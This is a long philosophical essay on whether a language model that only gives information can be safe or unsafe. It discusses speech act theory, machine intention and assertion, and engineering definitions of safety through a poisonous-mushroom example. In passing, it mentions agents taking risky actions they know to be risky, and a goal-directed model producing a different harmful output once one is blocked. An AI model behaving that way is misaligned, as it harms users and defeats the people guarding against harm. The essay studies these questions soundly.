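# Whether providing information counts as action, and what that means for the safety of language models

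## The argument that a system which only gives information cannot be unsafe

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them for recipes, medical opinions, legal advice and computer code. AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the practical work in this field concerns what the models write. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and testers try to get dangerous answers from them before release.

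Some critics think work on the safety of language models rests on a confusion, because a chatbot only puts words on a screen and somebody else has to swallow the pill or send the fraudulent email. If they are right, regulators who want to prevent harm should regulate the people who use the words, not the program that produced them.

The argument usually appears in a sentence or two of an essay about something else, with its premises unstated. The following is a rough reconstruction that includes them, since no published version seems to have exactly this form.

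1. Only actions are safe or unsafe.
2. A language model only provides information.
3. Providing information is not an action.
4. So a language model is neither safe nor unsafe, and safety belongs to whoever acts on the information.

"Providing information" covers giving someone facts, instructions, predictions or advice, whether or not they then use them.

Taken literally, premise 1 makes premises 2 and 3 unnecessary. If only actions can be safe, then no model can be safe, because a model is a thing and not an action. The same would be true of a bridge or a parachute. The argument needs the looser premise that a thing is safe or unsafe only because of the actions it performs. Premises 2 and 3 are then needed to show that the model only provides information and that providing information is not an action, so the model performs no action that could make it safe or unsafe. The second half of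 the conclusion still does not follow from the premises alone. It also assumes that some person acts on the information, and that this person's part in the harm leaves no part for anyone upstream.

### Close versions in print

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, comes closest to asserting all three premises. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued against proposals to license the development of the most capable models. He wrote that models are mathematical functions: "They don't do anything themselves — they can only calculate numbers." In his account, they become useful once someone connects them to a system that can do something. He inferred that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model causes no harm until someone uses it, and that regulators can at best make the use of models safe. In a footnote he added that developers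 should still think about ethics and impact, but need not ensure safety at the point of development.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a car with faulty brakes also harms nobody until someone drives it, yet a mechanic will call it unsafe even when it is parked. Howard's case rests mainly on a different claim, that nobody can build a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, that cannot be misused.

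Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, relied on the same idea. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, Ng (2025) compared AI to a laptop, writing that the technology is "neither safe nor unsafe" and that whether it does harm depends on how someone chooses to use it. But Ng does not accept premise 1. He listed blenders, buildings and food among the things that ought to be safe, and food performs no actions. He also wrote that an aeroplane is unsafe if it has a large chance of mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot. His conclusion therefore depends on AI being more like a laptop than like an aeroplane, and evidence that a chatbot often misleads careful users would count against that.

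Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, gave the bluntest version of this argument in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna*, where he wrote that language models "can never be harmful". He accepted that people may be gullible enough to trust everything a model tells them, and that their trust can hurt them, but he held that the models "on their own are harmless". To cause harm, he argued, an entity must make a plan with harm as its goal and divide the plan into subgoals. It must know that it has achieved the first subgoal before it moves on to the second, so it must be able to tell what has become true in the world. Saba concluded that language models cannot cause harm because they cannot tell what is true.

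The argument's first step holds only for deliberate harm. Saba sets aside hurricanes, earthquakes and knives in careless hands, which do damage without a plan, but a wrong answer to an honest question does harm in the same way. The last step is also out of date. When a model operates software, the surrounding program returns the result of each operation to it as text, so the model gets at least some evidence of whether the operation succeeded.

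Other writers accept part of the conclusion without relying on the premises. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies a context. They give the example of a phishing email, whose text is ordinary but which leads to a malicious web page or attachment that the model drafting the email never receives. The engineer Jeffrey Snover (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* that systems can be safe or unsafe but components cannot, and that an AI model is a component. Neither position does much to help a company that sells a finished chatbot, because a chatbot in use is a system in a specific context. OpenAI has nonetheless made a similar argument, telling a Florida federal court that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information,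 as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that a chatbot "only gives information" may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that a text-only system, meaning a language model that only displays text to a person, cannot be unsafe. The weak claim is that such a system is less dangerous than one whose output is carried out by machines.

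One clear case of an unsafe text-only system refutes the strong version of the argument. Such cases alone cannot refute the weak version, because it only compares text-only systems with systems that act physically. Testing it requires estimating how likely and how severe the harms are on each side. The result also depends on whether risk is counted per output or in total. A single answer may well carry less risk than a single movement of a robot's arm, but a chatbot with millions of readers carries more total risk than one robot in one kitchen.

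Most serious defenders of the distinction hold the weak version. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a frequent critic of language models, presented a form of it at Brown University in April 2026. He said that almost none of the current systems that produce actions can predict what those actions will cause, and that producing actions this way "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). His remarks don't imply that the same models are harmless when they only write.

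Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. They argue that "understanding is intrinsically safer than acting". They admit that a forecast about an election could change the election, and suggest that the system should make its forecasts as if it did not exist, or withhold any forecast that would have such an influence. They distinguish systems that pursue goals from systems that do not, whereas premise 2 concerns only a system's output. A chatbot whose training rewards it for pleasing people could therefore count as dangerous by their distinction even if it produced only text. Proposals for an oracle, an AI system that may only answer questions, have the same ambiguity between having no goals and producing only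 text.

Showing that a system cannot be unsafe does not show that it is safe. The forum essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* points out that engineers verify a system against requirements it could fail to meet, such as a metal rod holding a given load at a given temperature. If no result could count as failure, a pass means nothing. So anyone who accepts the strong version of the argument has to give up the claim that chatbots are safe as well as the claim that they are dangerous. The essay also concludes that a model released without any standard is unsafe, which is harder to defend. One commenter objected that a rod is exactly as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it.

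### From a prompt to a text, and from a text to an effect

Premise 2 is about what language models do, so assessing it requires looking at how they work. Suppose a user describes a white mushroom growing under an oak and asks whether it is good to eat.

Software first splits this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model, a long calculation with billions of adjustable values called weights, takes in these numbers and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i*, with score zᵢ, is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens *j*. In an invented example, the reply so far reads "This mushroom is", and the model assigns 55% to "edible", 30% to "poisonous" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. Separate software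 then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply, and the software then turns the numbers back into text.

The model's weights come from training. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun explains that developers replace some of the words in a text with blanks and train the network to fill them in. For a chatbot, the blank is always the next token. Developers then adjust the weights further, often using ratings from people who compare answers. Nothing in the process inspects the mushroom. Because the choice of token is partly random, two users who ask the same question may get different answers, one "edible" and the other "poisonous".

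This account supports Howard's description of models as functions that turn numbers into numbers, but it also shows that premise 2 is ambiguous. If "language model" means the calculation alone, then it does not provide information, because it only returns a list of probabilities and other software writes the sentence. The same is true of the calculation inside a robot, so an argument about the bare calculation would also imply that the robot's model cannot be unsafe, a conclusion most people who make the argument do not want. If "language model" means the assembled product, then premise 2 is true of some products and false of others, depending on where the text goes.

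In a text-only system, the model's output goes only to a screen or loudspeaker. In a tool-using agent, some of the text goes to software that executes it. The developer's prompt describes the available tools and the format for requesting them. When the output matches that format, the surrounding program carries out the request, such as sending a message, deleting a file or making a payment. In an embodied system, the output goes to a controller that moves a physical machine. In some designs, the tokens represent movements instead of words. All of these systems produce tokens through the same loop but send them to different receivers.

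The same loop does not guarantee the same behaviour. Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models with knowledge of a risk often still took the risky action when they worked as agents, with pass rates below 26%. A model's good answers on a screen are therefore poor evidence of what operations it will request.

### One sentence about a mushroom

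Without anyone meaning harm, the false sentence "this mushroom is edible" could be written about a species that destroys the liver. It could appear in a printed mushroom guide (readers of one such guide sued its publisher in the United States), a chatbot's answer, the working notes of an agent that orders ingredients for a dinner, or the output of a kitchen robot's model just before the robot cooks.

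| Where the sentence appears | What receives it | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Printed guide | A reader | Whether to believe it, pick the mushroom, cook it and eat it |
| Chatbot's answer | A reader, who can ask again | The same |
| Ordering agent | Software that places the order | Whether to cook and eat what arrives |
| Kitchen robot | A controller that moves the arm | Whether to eat dinner |

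In every row of the table, someone chooses to eat the mushroom, but their chance to doubt the claim that it is edible shrinks from row to row. A reader of the guide sees the word "edible" and can compare the gills with a photograph, while the robot's dinner guest may never learn that the claim was made.

The mushroom example also tests the argument on the kind of harm that similar published arguments cover least. Howard, Ng, and Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, where the comparison with pens and laptops has some force, but the person with the mushroom isn't misusing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude reliance on flawed medical or legal advice from their thesis, and grant that it makes sense to study the models themselves for such harms. Ng's own company published a warning, *AI Turns Deadly*, that an innocent question about food or health might get a fatal answer.

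### Where the criticisms land

Safety engineers object to premise 1 because they assess a whole system in its context of use, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout and speed limits, which perform no actions. On this approach, it makes sense to ask whether a chatbot that answers foragers' questions is safe, given its typical users and error rate.

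Premise 2 fails most clearly for the ordering agent and the robot, where the text causes something to happen before anyone has read it. Some forecasts also cast doubt on the premise. Publishing a prediction that a bank will fail, for example, can change the chance that it does, so the prediction does more than describe the world to its readers.

Philosophers of language dispute premise 3. They argue that advising, warning or assuring someone is doing something with words, which they call a speech act. A mycologist who tells a friend that a mushroom is edible has done something the friend can reproach her for. It is harder to say whether a chatbot's output is also a speech act, and if so whose, because premise 3 could be false of people but true of programs.

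Someone could grant all three premises and still resist the conclusion. Moral philosophers and lawyers ask when another person's free decision, called an intervening choice, relieves whoever supplied the information of responsibility. The forager's choice is a poor candidate because it rests on a falsehood that the chatbot supplied. Researchers who study misuse ask how much more likely a person is to succeed with the model's help than with the best alternative source. This difference is called uplift, and it can be large even though the person does all the acting. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* combines the two concerns in a test for chatbots. The system should ask whether a statement is true, whether it is true for this user, and whether "acting on it" is safe. This test is consistent with premise 1, that safety depends on the eating, but it still gives the adviser the job of checking.

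## Whether producing text is an action, for people and for language models

According to premise 3, providing information is not an action. Whether that is true depends on what an action is. Philosophers developed their accounts of action with people in mind, so it helps to start with the mycologist, who looks into her friend's basket and tells him that the white mushroom in it is edible, and then turn to the chatbot.

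### When a person acts

Many things that happen to a person, such as sneezing, hair growth and slipping on wet leaves, are not actions. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe offered a way to distinguish actions from such events. She argued that people do something intentionally if it makes sense to ask them "Why?" and expect a reason. "To clear the path" is a reason for sweeping up leaves, but nobody has a reason of that sort for slipping on them. The question also does not apply if someone can honestly reply that they did not know they were doing the thing.

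Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the tank of a house from a well that someone has poisoned. He is moving his arm, pumping water, filling the tank and poisoning the household. Anscombe counted this as one action with four descriptions. If the man doesn't know about the poison, his action is intentional under the description "pumping water" but unintentional under the description "poisoning the household".

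Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, built a definition on this idea in his essay "Agency" (1971). An event is someone's action if she did it intentionally under at least one description. Suppose a man empties a cup that he thinks holds tea, but it holds coffee. He did not mean to spill coffee, but spilling it was his action, because he meant to empty the cup. If someone jogs his elbow and the coffee spills, the spill is not his action. The definition also handles honest mistakes well. A mycologist who misidentifies the mushroom does not intend to misinform her friend, but misinforming him is still her action, because she intends to tell him what the mushroom is, and in this case telling him is misinforming him.

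Joel Feinberg, in "Action and Responsibility" (1965), gave the name "accordion effect" to the way people stretch or squeeze the description of a single act. A man who turns a key may, with the same movements, open a door and startle the person behind it. If that person dies of the shock, people may say that he killed her. The mycologist likewise moved her lips, uttered a sentence, told her friend that the mushroom was edible and reassured him. If he eats it and dies, some people would say that she killed him, and others would not, because he chose to eat it. They disagree about responsibility, but the shorter descriptions are still true. She told him that the mushroom was edible, and telling him was an action even if he throws it away.

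Davidson noticed that the accordion effect applies only to agents. If a batter hits a ball through a window, the batter broke the window. People may also say that the ball broke it, but hardly anyone says the bat did, although the bat's movement was one of the causes. Anyone who says "the chatbot killed him" in the same sense as "the mycologist killed him" must first show that the chatbot is more like the batter than the bat.

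### What people do with words

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker performs. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain meaning. When the mycologist says "this mushroom is edible", she refers to the mushroom in the basket and describes it as fit to eat. The illocutionary act is what she does *in* saying it, here assuring her friend that he can eat it. The perlocutionary act is what she brings about *by* saying it. She convinces him and gets him to cook it.

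The illocutionary act can change while the words stay the same. The essay *Doing Things With Words* gives the example "the bull is about to charge", which a speaker can use to warn, inform or merely describe. "This mushroom is edible" can be an assurance between friends, a student's answer in an exam or a greengrocer's recommendation. It can also be a line in a play, in which case the actor assures nobody of anything. The perlocutionary act depends on the listener. If a sceptical friend bins the mushroom, the mycologist has failed to convince him, but she has still assured him that it was edible, provided he heard and understood her.

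Informing someone is an illocutionary act, like warning or assuring, so premise 3 is false of a person who sets out to inform another. Someone who says "I only gave him information" is using the accordion effect to describe the act narrowly, as mere locution, and to attribute everything else to the listener.

Refusing to answer is also an action. Saying "I'd rather not say" is a speech act, and the mycologist could have a good or bad reason for it. Philosophers disagree about whether deliberate silence is an action or the deliberate absence of one, since it involves no bodily movement. Suppose she recognises a deadly mushroom, watches her friend slice it and decides to say nothing. Anscombe's question applies, because he could ask why she didn't tell him and expect a reason. It would not apply if she had never looked at the chopping board, because she would not have chosen to stay silent.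 Sometimes, though, silence clearly communicates something. If the friend holds up the mushroom and says "stop me if this is poisonous", she tells him it is safe by staying silent.

This bears on how developers train chatbots to refuse. A refusal may well be safer than an answer, but the reason can't be that refusing does nothing. A forager who gets no help from the chatbot still has the mushroom and may be hungry enough to eat it.

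Premise 3 still has some merit, because people sometimes provide information without acting, as when they talk in their sleep or blush. A burglar who reads the mycologist's notebook learns where she picks truffles, though she has not told him. So providing information is an action if and only if somebody does it intentionally under some description. The argument about chatbots works only if they provide information as the notebook does, without acting.

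### Whether a language model can intend anything

The most direct case for premise 3 rests on intention. Gubelmann (2024), in *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them*, agrees with Austin that using language is acting, apart from niche uses. Acting requires intentions, and he denies that language models have any, because they are the wrong kind of being. He relies on Kant's distinction between organisms and artefacts. An organism, even a very simple one, works to keep itself going and in that sense has goals of its own, while an artefact is a mechanism that has none, however well it performs.

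Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar conclusion and call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". In their view, it has no autonomous agency but can take part in tasks that have a purposeful structure without having any purpose in doing so.

The step from "not an organism" to "no intentions" seems to be the weak one. A company is not an organism either, yet people ordinarily count its announcements as things the company did. Gubelmann could answer that a company gets its intentions from its staff, and that a language model has no staff inside it. A better reply is to look for something inside the model that functions as an intention. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) points to experiments by Todd and colleagues (2023), who found compact patterns of internal activity that correspond to a task, such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's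 capital. The experimenters could make a model start or stop performing the task across a wide range of prompts by intervening on these patterns. A pattern that steers the output does part of what an intention does. It still falls well short of what Anscombe asked for, because the experiments don't show that the model had a reason for doing the task.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that language models perform even the lowest layer of action Austin describes, which is saying something meaningful. They argue that a speaker's intentions settle what her words mean on a given occasion, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners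 assume she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixed what she said, rather than her listeners' reasonable interpretation.

They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and people could have given it any of endlessly many meanings. Conventions of language narrow the choice, but a speaker must still be following one convention rather than another. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and on their account Sita's intention determines which English she is speaking. Without an intention behind it, a chatbot's "this mushroom is edible" would not even mean that the mushroom is edible.

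The usual reply is that a model can defer to the people whose language it learned. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" never met him, but they can refer to him by relying on everyone else who uses it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that deference happens. Sita, for example, might repeat somebody's remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant. But the meaning then still depends on the earlier speaker's intention, and they think such cases are rare for ambiguous words.

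This answer is stronger for "bat" than for the mushroom. A model that learned "bat" from millions of writers has picked up both uses, so something else must determine which one applies. In the forager's conversation, the user's question does much to determine the meaning, because he described one mushroom and asked about eating it. When they discuss words such as "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside outputs that get their interpretation from the user's prompt. They also grant that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. If people can learn from a text, it can also mislead them, whatever it literally means.

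Other accounts require a speaker to have thoughts about the listener. Paul Grice (1957) held that a speaker intends the listener to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot meet conditions of this sort, because understanding other minds takes a causal theory of them and language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. Models' reasoning about other people's thoughts was indeed brittle in the tests that Williams and Bayne reviewed, though those tests date from 2024 or earlier. Williams and Bayne also doubt that ordinary adults form Grice's three intentions in most conversations, and children under three arguably can't. If the condition excludes a good deal of human talk, a model's failure to meet it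 is little reason to deny that the model performs speech acts.

### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, treat assertion as a social practice with two requirements. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their purpose is to be true or informative, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction the speaker. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because the purpose of its outputs is to be likely continuations of a text. A model that developers have tuned for correctness, or for keeping to its sources, may meet this requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn conclude that even these models fail the second.

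A friend who keeps getting mushrooms wrong is sanctioned, roughly, when people stop believing her and she notices and minds. Williams and Bayne set out three corresponding conditions. Others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and tuning on human ratings arguably makes it sensitive to their judgement. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot, since that would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

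They defend the last condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button people press when the reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it would be odd to say that the thermometer asserts that the temperature is 19 degrees. They think this is because it has nothing at stake.

One could object that some human speakers also have nothing at stake. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still tell his daughter where the money is. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is still the kind of being that can lose something, and that the practice of asserting developed among such beings. That seems right about the man, but the argument then depends on whether chatbots can have interests, which is at least as hard to settle as whether they can assert.

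The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a similar complaint from the reader's side. People who assert something stake their reputation on it and open themselves to questions, whereas the essay describes a sentence from a language model as "said by no one, to no one". Chatbots do answer follow-up questions. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces a conversation in which a user asks for the time in Tokyo and the model gives it to the minute, although it has no clock. When the user challenges the answer, the reply retracts it and apologises. A person who did this would have embarrassed herself and might be more careful with the next questioner, but nothing in the exchange suggests that the next user would get a better answer from the model.

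DeVilling nevertheless classifies the first reply as an unjustified assertion. He says explicitly that he is not attributing a mind to the model. For him, text is an assertion if its form and use make it function as a claim for its readers. Butlin and Viebahn think assertion requires a certain kind of speaker, so they could agree with him on every fact about the Tokyo conversation and still disagree about whether anyone asserted anything.

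### Speaking a little

Williams and Bayne think that both sides are partly right. In support of the view that chatbots make assertions, they note that informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's purpose. Chatbots also switch between modes, such as writing fiction and answering factual questions. A false sentence counts as an error in a factual answer but not in a short story, and this distinction makes little sense unless some outputs present things as facts. Chatbots also do much of what people expect of someone who has asserted something, including defending the statement, explaining it and sometimes retracting it.

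The objections to this view concern understanding, intention, other minds and sanction. Williams and Bayne argue that each objection shows only that models have the relevant capacity in part. On belief, for example, they cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found directions in the internal activity of two models that track whether a statement is true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This capacity goes beyond a thermometer's, but most philosophers would require more for belief.

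Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who, when a parent asks what she did today, answers "zoo!". She is on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo, but it isn't obvious that she has asserted it. They call this proto-assertion and apply the term to chatbots, while denying that chatbots are otherwise much like toddlers. The concept also lets them deal with the thermometer, which cannot explain its reading, change modes or do most of the other things that go with asserting. They think it would become less and less odd to count the thermometer as a proto-asserter if someone added those abilities one at a time.

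Not everyone accepts that speech acts come in degrees. Green and Michel (2022), in a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, say that promising, asserting and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Promises do seem to be qualitative, because someone who has half promised to come to dinner has either promised or not. But the capacity to promise can develop gradually, and Williams and Bayne's claim is mainly about that capacity. If they are right that chatbots partly assert, then premise 3, the flat statement that chatbots merely provide information and do nothing, is at best partly true.

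### Make-believe and speaking for someone else

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, keeps the strict theories and explains away the appearance of speech. He reports three standard reasons for thinking that chatbot text is literally meaningless: the words lack the right causal links to the world, no communicative intention lies behind them, and the program does not follow conventions. On one account, following a convention requires having the option to do otherwise, which is why driving on the left is a convention and a heartbeat is not. Programs that draw tokens at random could produce different text on another run, but a random draw is hardly the sort of option the account requires.

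People still converse easily with chatbots, and Mallory explains this as a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who knows things. His main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' statements into questions. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it for months, but still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could produce delusion. Mallory thinks the secretary could have been imagining a therapist while knowing that it was a program.

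Some make-believe also teaches people about the real world. A listener who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot imagines the country as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks that people learn from chatbots in a similar way, and that any adequate account must allow for this. A comment under *LLM-generated text is not testimony* describes a similar case, in which players at a live role-playing event solved a logic puzzle while staying in character.

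Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, since both would be props and the chatbot merely a better one. That seems a fair complaint about fictionalism as a theory of speech, but the forager faces a different problem. A stage dagger is safe because the stabbing happens only in the play, whereas people who use make-believe to find out what they can eat may act on the answer in real life, even if it is wrong.

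Another way to explain why a chatbot seems to tell people things is to say that somebody else speaks through it. Philip Nickel (2013) compared machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for flour. When she asks for the flour, she is conveying her father's request. On this view, the company that runs the chatbot tells the forager that his mushroom is edible.

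The comparison works best when an organisation has endorsed the outputs in advance. Green and Michel imagine a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines, and nobody would doubt that the department has fined the driver. With a general-purpose chatbot, however, no employee of the company has seen the sentence about the mushroom, and most would be horrified by it. Williams and Bayne therefore find no clear candidate for the person on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. They also take over a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If a chatbot is like a proxy who reads out a script, it only passes on someone else's words, and chatbots do more than that. If it is like a proxy who speaks freely, it makes its own assertions about what its principal thinks, and we again have to ask about understanding and sanction. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that treating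 chatbots as proxies leaves gaps in who is responsible for what they output.

Even if the proxy view worked, it would do little to help anyone defend the argument. It preserves premise 3 for the program by attributing the action to the company, so the finished product would involve an agent who tells people things.

Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, criticizes much of this research for applying assumptions about human speakers to systems that do not fit them. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks the disputes fail to separate distinct dimensions of meaning and agency. The mushroom sentence supports this view to some extent. It can be wrong about the mushroom, and a reader can infer from it that dinner is safe, even though nobody vouches for it. A single answer to whether the model "speaks" does not distinguish these features.

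### Accounts that ask for much less

Some writers use "agent" so broadly that producing text counts as an action by definition. This usage usually comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. At each step *t*, a system is in a state sₜ and selects an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ), where π, the "policy", is the rule that gives the probabilities. The system then moves to a new state. Training adjusts π to raise the expected reward.

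When developers tune a chatbot this way, they commonly define the state as the prompt plus the reply so far, and the action as the next token. The policy is the model, and the new state is the old text with one token added. The reward is a score for the finished reply, often from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Under these definitions, choosing "edible" and choosing "this" are both actions.

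That proves very little, because the same vocabulary fits a thermostat, whose state is the temperature of the room and whose actions are switching the heating on and off. It even fits plain text prediction. A program that gets one point whenever its chosen token matches the next token of an existing document is taking actions for reward, although it learns only to predict documents. The definition also leaves out what made the mycologist's remark an action, such as having a reason and addressing her friend. A critic who denies that chatbots act and an engineer who calls every token an action may therefore not disagree, since they may mean different things by "action".

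A functional account can be more demanding without requiring a mind. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes roughly that a system is an agent if it would have behaved differently had its actions affected the world differently. A model trained only on existing documents does badly on this test because nobody reacted to its outputs during training, so different reactions could not have changed it. A chatbot tuned on ratings does better, because if the raters had preferred more cautious answers about mushrooms, it would now produce them.

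But the chatbot's behaviour adapted to what raters liked, and presumably no rater ate the mushroom. So the chatbot may be an agent to some degree when it wins approval, but not when its answer leads to someone being poisoned. One could also argue that the adapting happened in training and the finished model is only its product. That argument has some force if the model's weights stay fixed while people use it, although its answers still change with what users write earlier in a conversation.

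The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls language models agents without intelligence. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* responds that AI research should call something an "agent" only if things can be "up to" it. This definition is vaguer than the engineers', but it better captures what worries people, because it excludes things like thermostats, which don't worry them.

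### Whether the danger depends on the answer

Text from a language model can be dangerous even if producing it is not an action, just as a rotten footbridge or a mislabeled jar can be. If a chatbot tells a forager that a poisonous mushroom is edible, he can be poisoned whether or not the chatbot asserted anything. Williams and Bayne mention ants that happen to spell out a sentence in the sand. If the ants spelled "edible" beside a death cap, they would have asserted nothing, but a walker who trusted the word could still die. *Doing Things With Words* makes this point about warnings: a model's "you should evacuate" can clear a building whether or not anyone has performed the act of warning.

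So even if premise 3 were true of every language model, the argument would still depend on premise 1, and the footbridge example is a problem for that premise.

The wording of the text affects the danger, even if there is no speaker. DeVilling imagines a model that gives answers with 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right, so its confidence is perfectly accurate. If every reply reads "The answer is X", users who trust it will be wrong three times in ten, with no hint of when to check. The same model could say that it was unsure without its answers becoming any more accurate. Austin's distinction is useful here whatever one thinks about machine minds, because readers treat a flat assurance differently from a guess.

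Intentions also matter because they affect whether correcting an error is enough to prevent harm. If a storm turns a signpost so that it sends walkers towards a cliff, turning it back solves the problem. But a person who wants the walkers to fall will look for another way. Likewise, if a language model has anything like a goal, blocking one harmful output may lead it to produce a different one, so people guarding against harm have to plan for that.

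## What safety is a property of

Someone who holds premise 1, that a thing is safe or unsafe only because of the actions it performs, could reply to the example of the rotten footbridge that crossing the bridge is unsafe, and that calling the bridge itself unsafe is a loose way of talking. Whether this reply works depends on what "safe" means and what it describes. Writers on AI have applied the word to actions, outputs, models and whole systems that include the people using them. Each use leads to a different judgment of the false sentence "this mushroom is edible".

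The usual definition in safety engineering leaves the choice open. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety for the committees that write technical standards, long defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and the current edition differs only slightly in wording. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Almost nothing is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable, and a blade is acceptable on a kitchen knife but not on a toy. The definition does not mention actions, and a risk can come from a plank, a wrong label or a missing handrail. Deriving premise 1 from the definition therefore requires a further argument that all risk comes from actions.

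AI researchers have not settled on a narrower meaning of safety. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) records that participants, mostly computer scientists and engineers, had no single concise definition. Safety could mean that a generative AI model does not make up facts, or that an autonomous aircraft does not hit anything.

### Actions

Control engineers can define a safe action quite precisely. They specify which states a machine is allowed to be in and call these the safe set. For a drone flying indoors, the safe set might contain every position below the ceiling. An action counts as safe if it keeps the machine in that set.

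Suppose the safe set for a dinner contains every state in which nobody has swallowed a poisonous mushroom. Eating a death cap leaves the set, but telling someone that it is edible does not, because nobody has swallowed it yet. Premise 1 depends on this result. But picking, slicing and frying the mushroom also stay inside the set, so by this definition a kitchen robot that cooks a death cap and serves it to a guest has performed only safe actions.

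Engineers avoid results like this by making the safe set smaller. A car doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no sensible safe set would include that state, because the car can no longer avoid the crash. A set that also leaves out states from which harm is merely likely would exclude the served dinner. It would probably also exclude the state the chatbot's sentence produced, in which a hungry forager has a death cap in his basket and believes he can eat it. So the definition counts the robot and the chatbot as either both safe or both unsafe, depending on which states the set includes.

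Whether an action is safe also seems to depend on its surroundings. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, Nancy Leveson draws on decades of work on accidents involving software. She compares firing a gun away from oneself in an empty desert with doing the same in a crowded shopping mall. The action is the same, but it is safe only in the desert. The workshop participants agreed on a milder version of this point, that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs assistance.

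Some accidents happen because nobody takes a necessary action. In another of Leveson's examples, a pilot does not realise that the aircraft is stalling and so never makes the movement that would save it. A chatbot that supplies a recipe for "the white mushrooms I found under the oak" without a warning may have a similar fault, even if every sentence in the recipe is true.

### Outputs

The first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published in January 2025, defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs" and gave providing dangerous information to users as its first example. Under this definition, safety depends on what a system produces, so the mushroom sentence is a safety failure as soon as it appears on the screen, and premise 1 is false.

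Roel Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objected that this definition concentrates on the model's outputs. He granted that its other two examples, use for nefarious purposes and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, concern what happens around the model. He also objected to the glossary's use of the word "system", which covered models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, but not users. Dobbe argued that this makes it hard to understand harm that arises between a person and an interface, and that it excludes remedies such as training people or banning a use.

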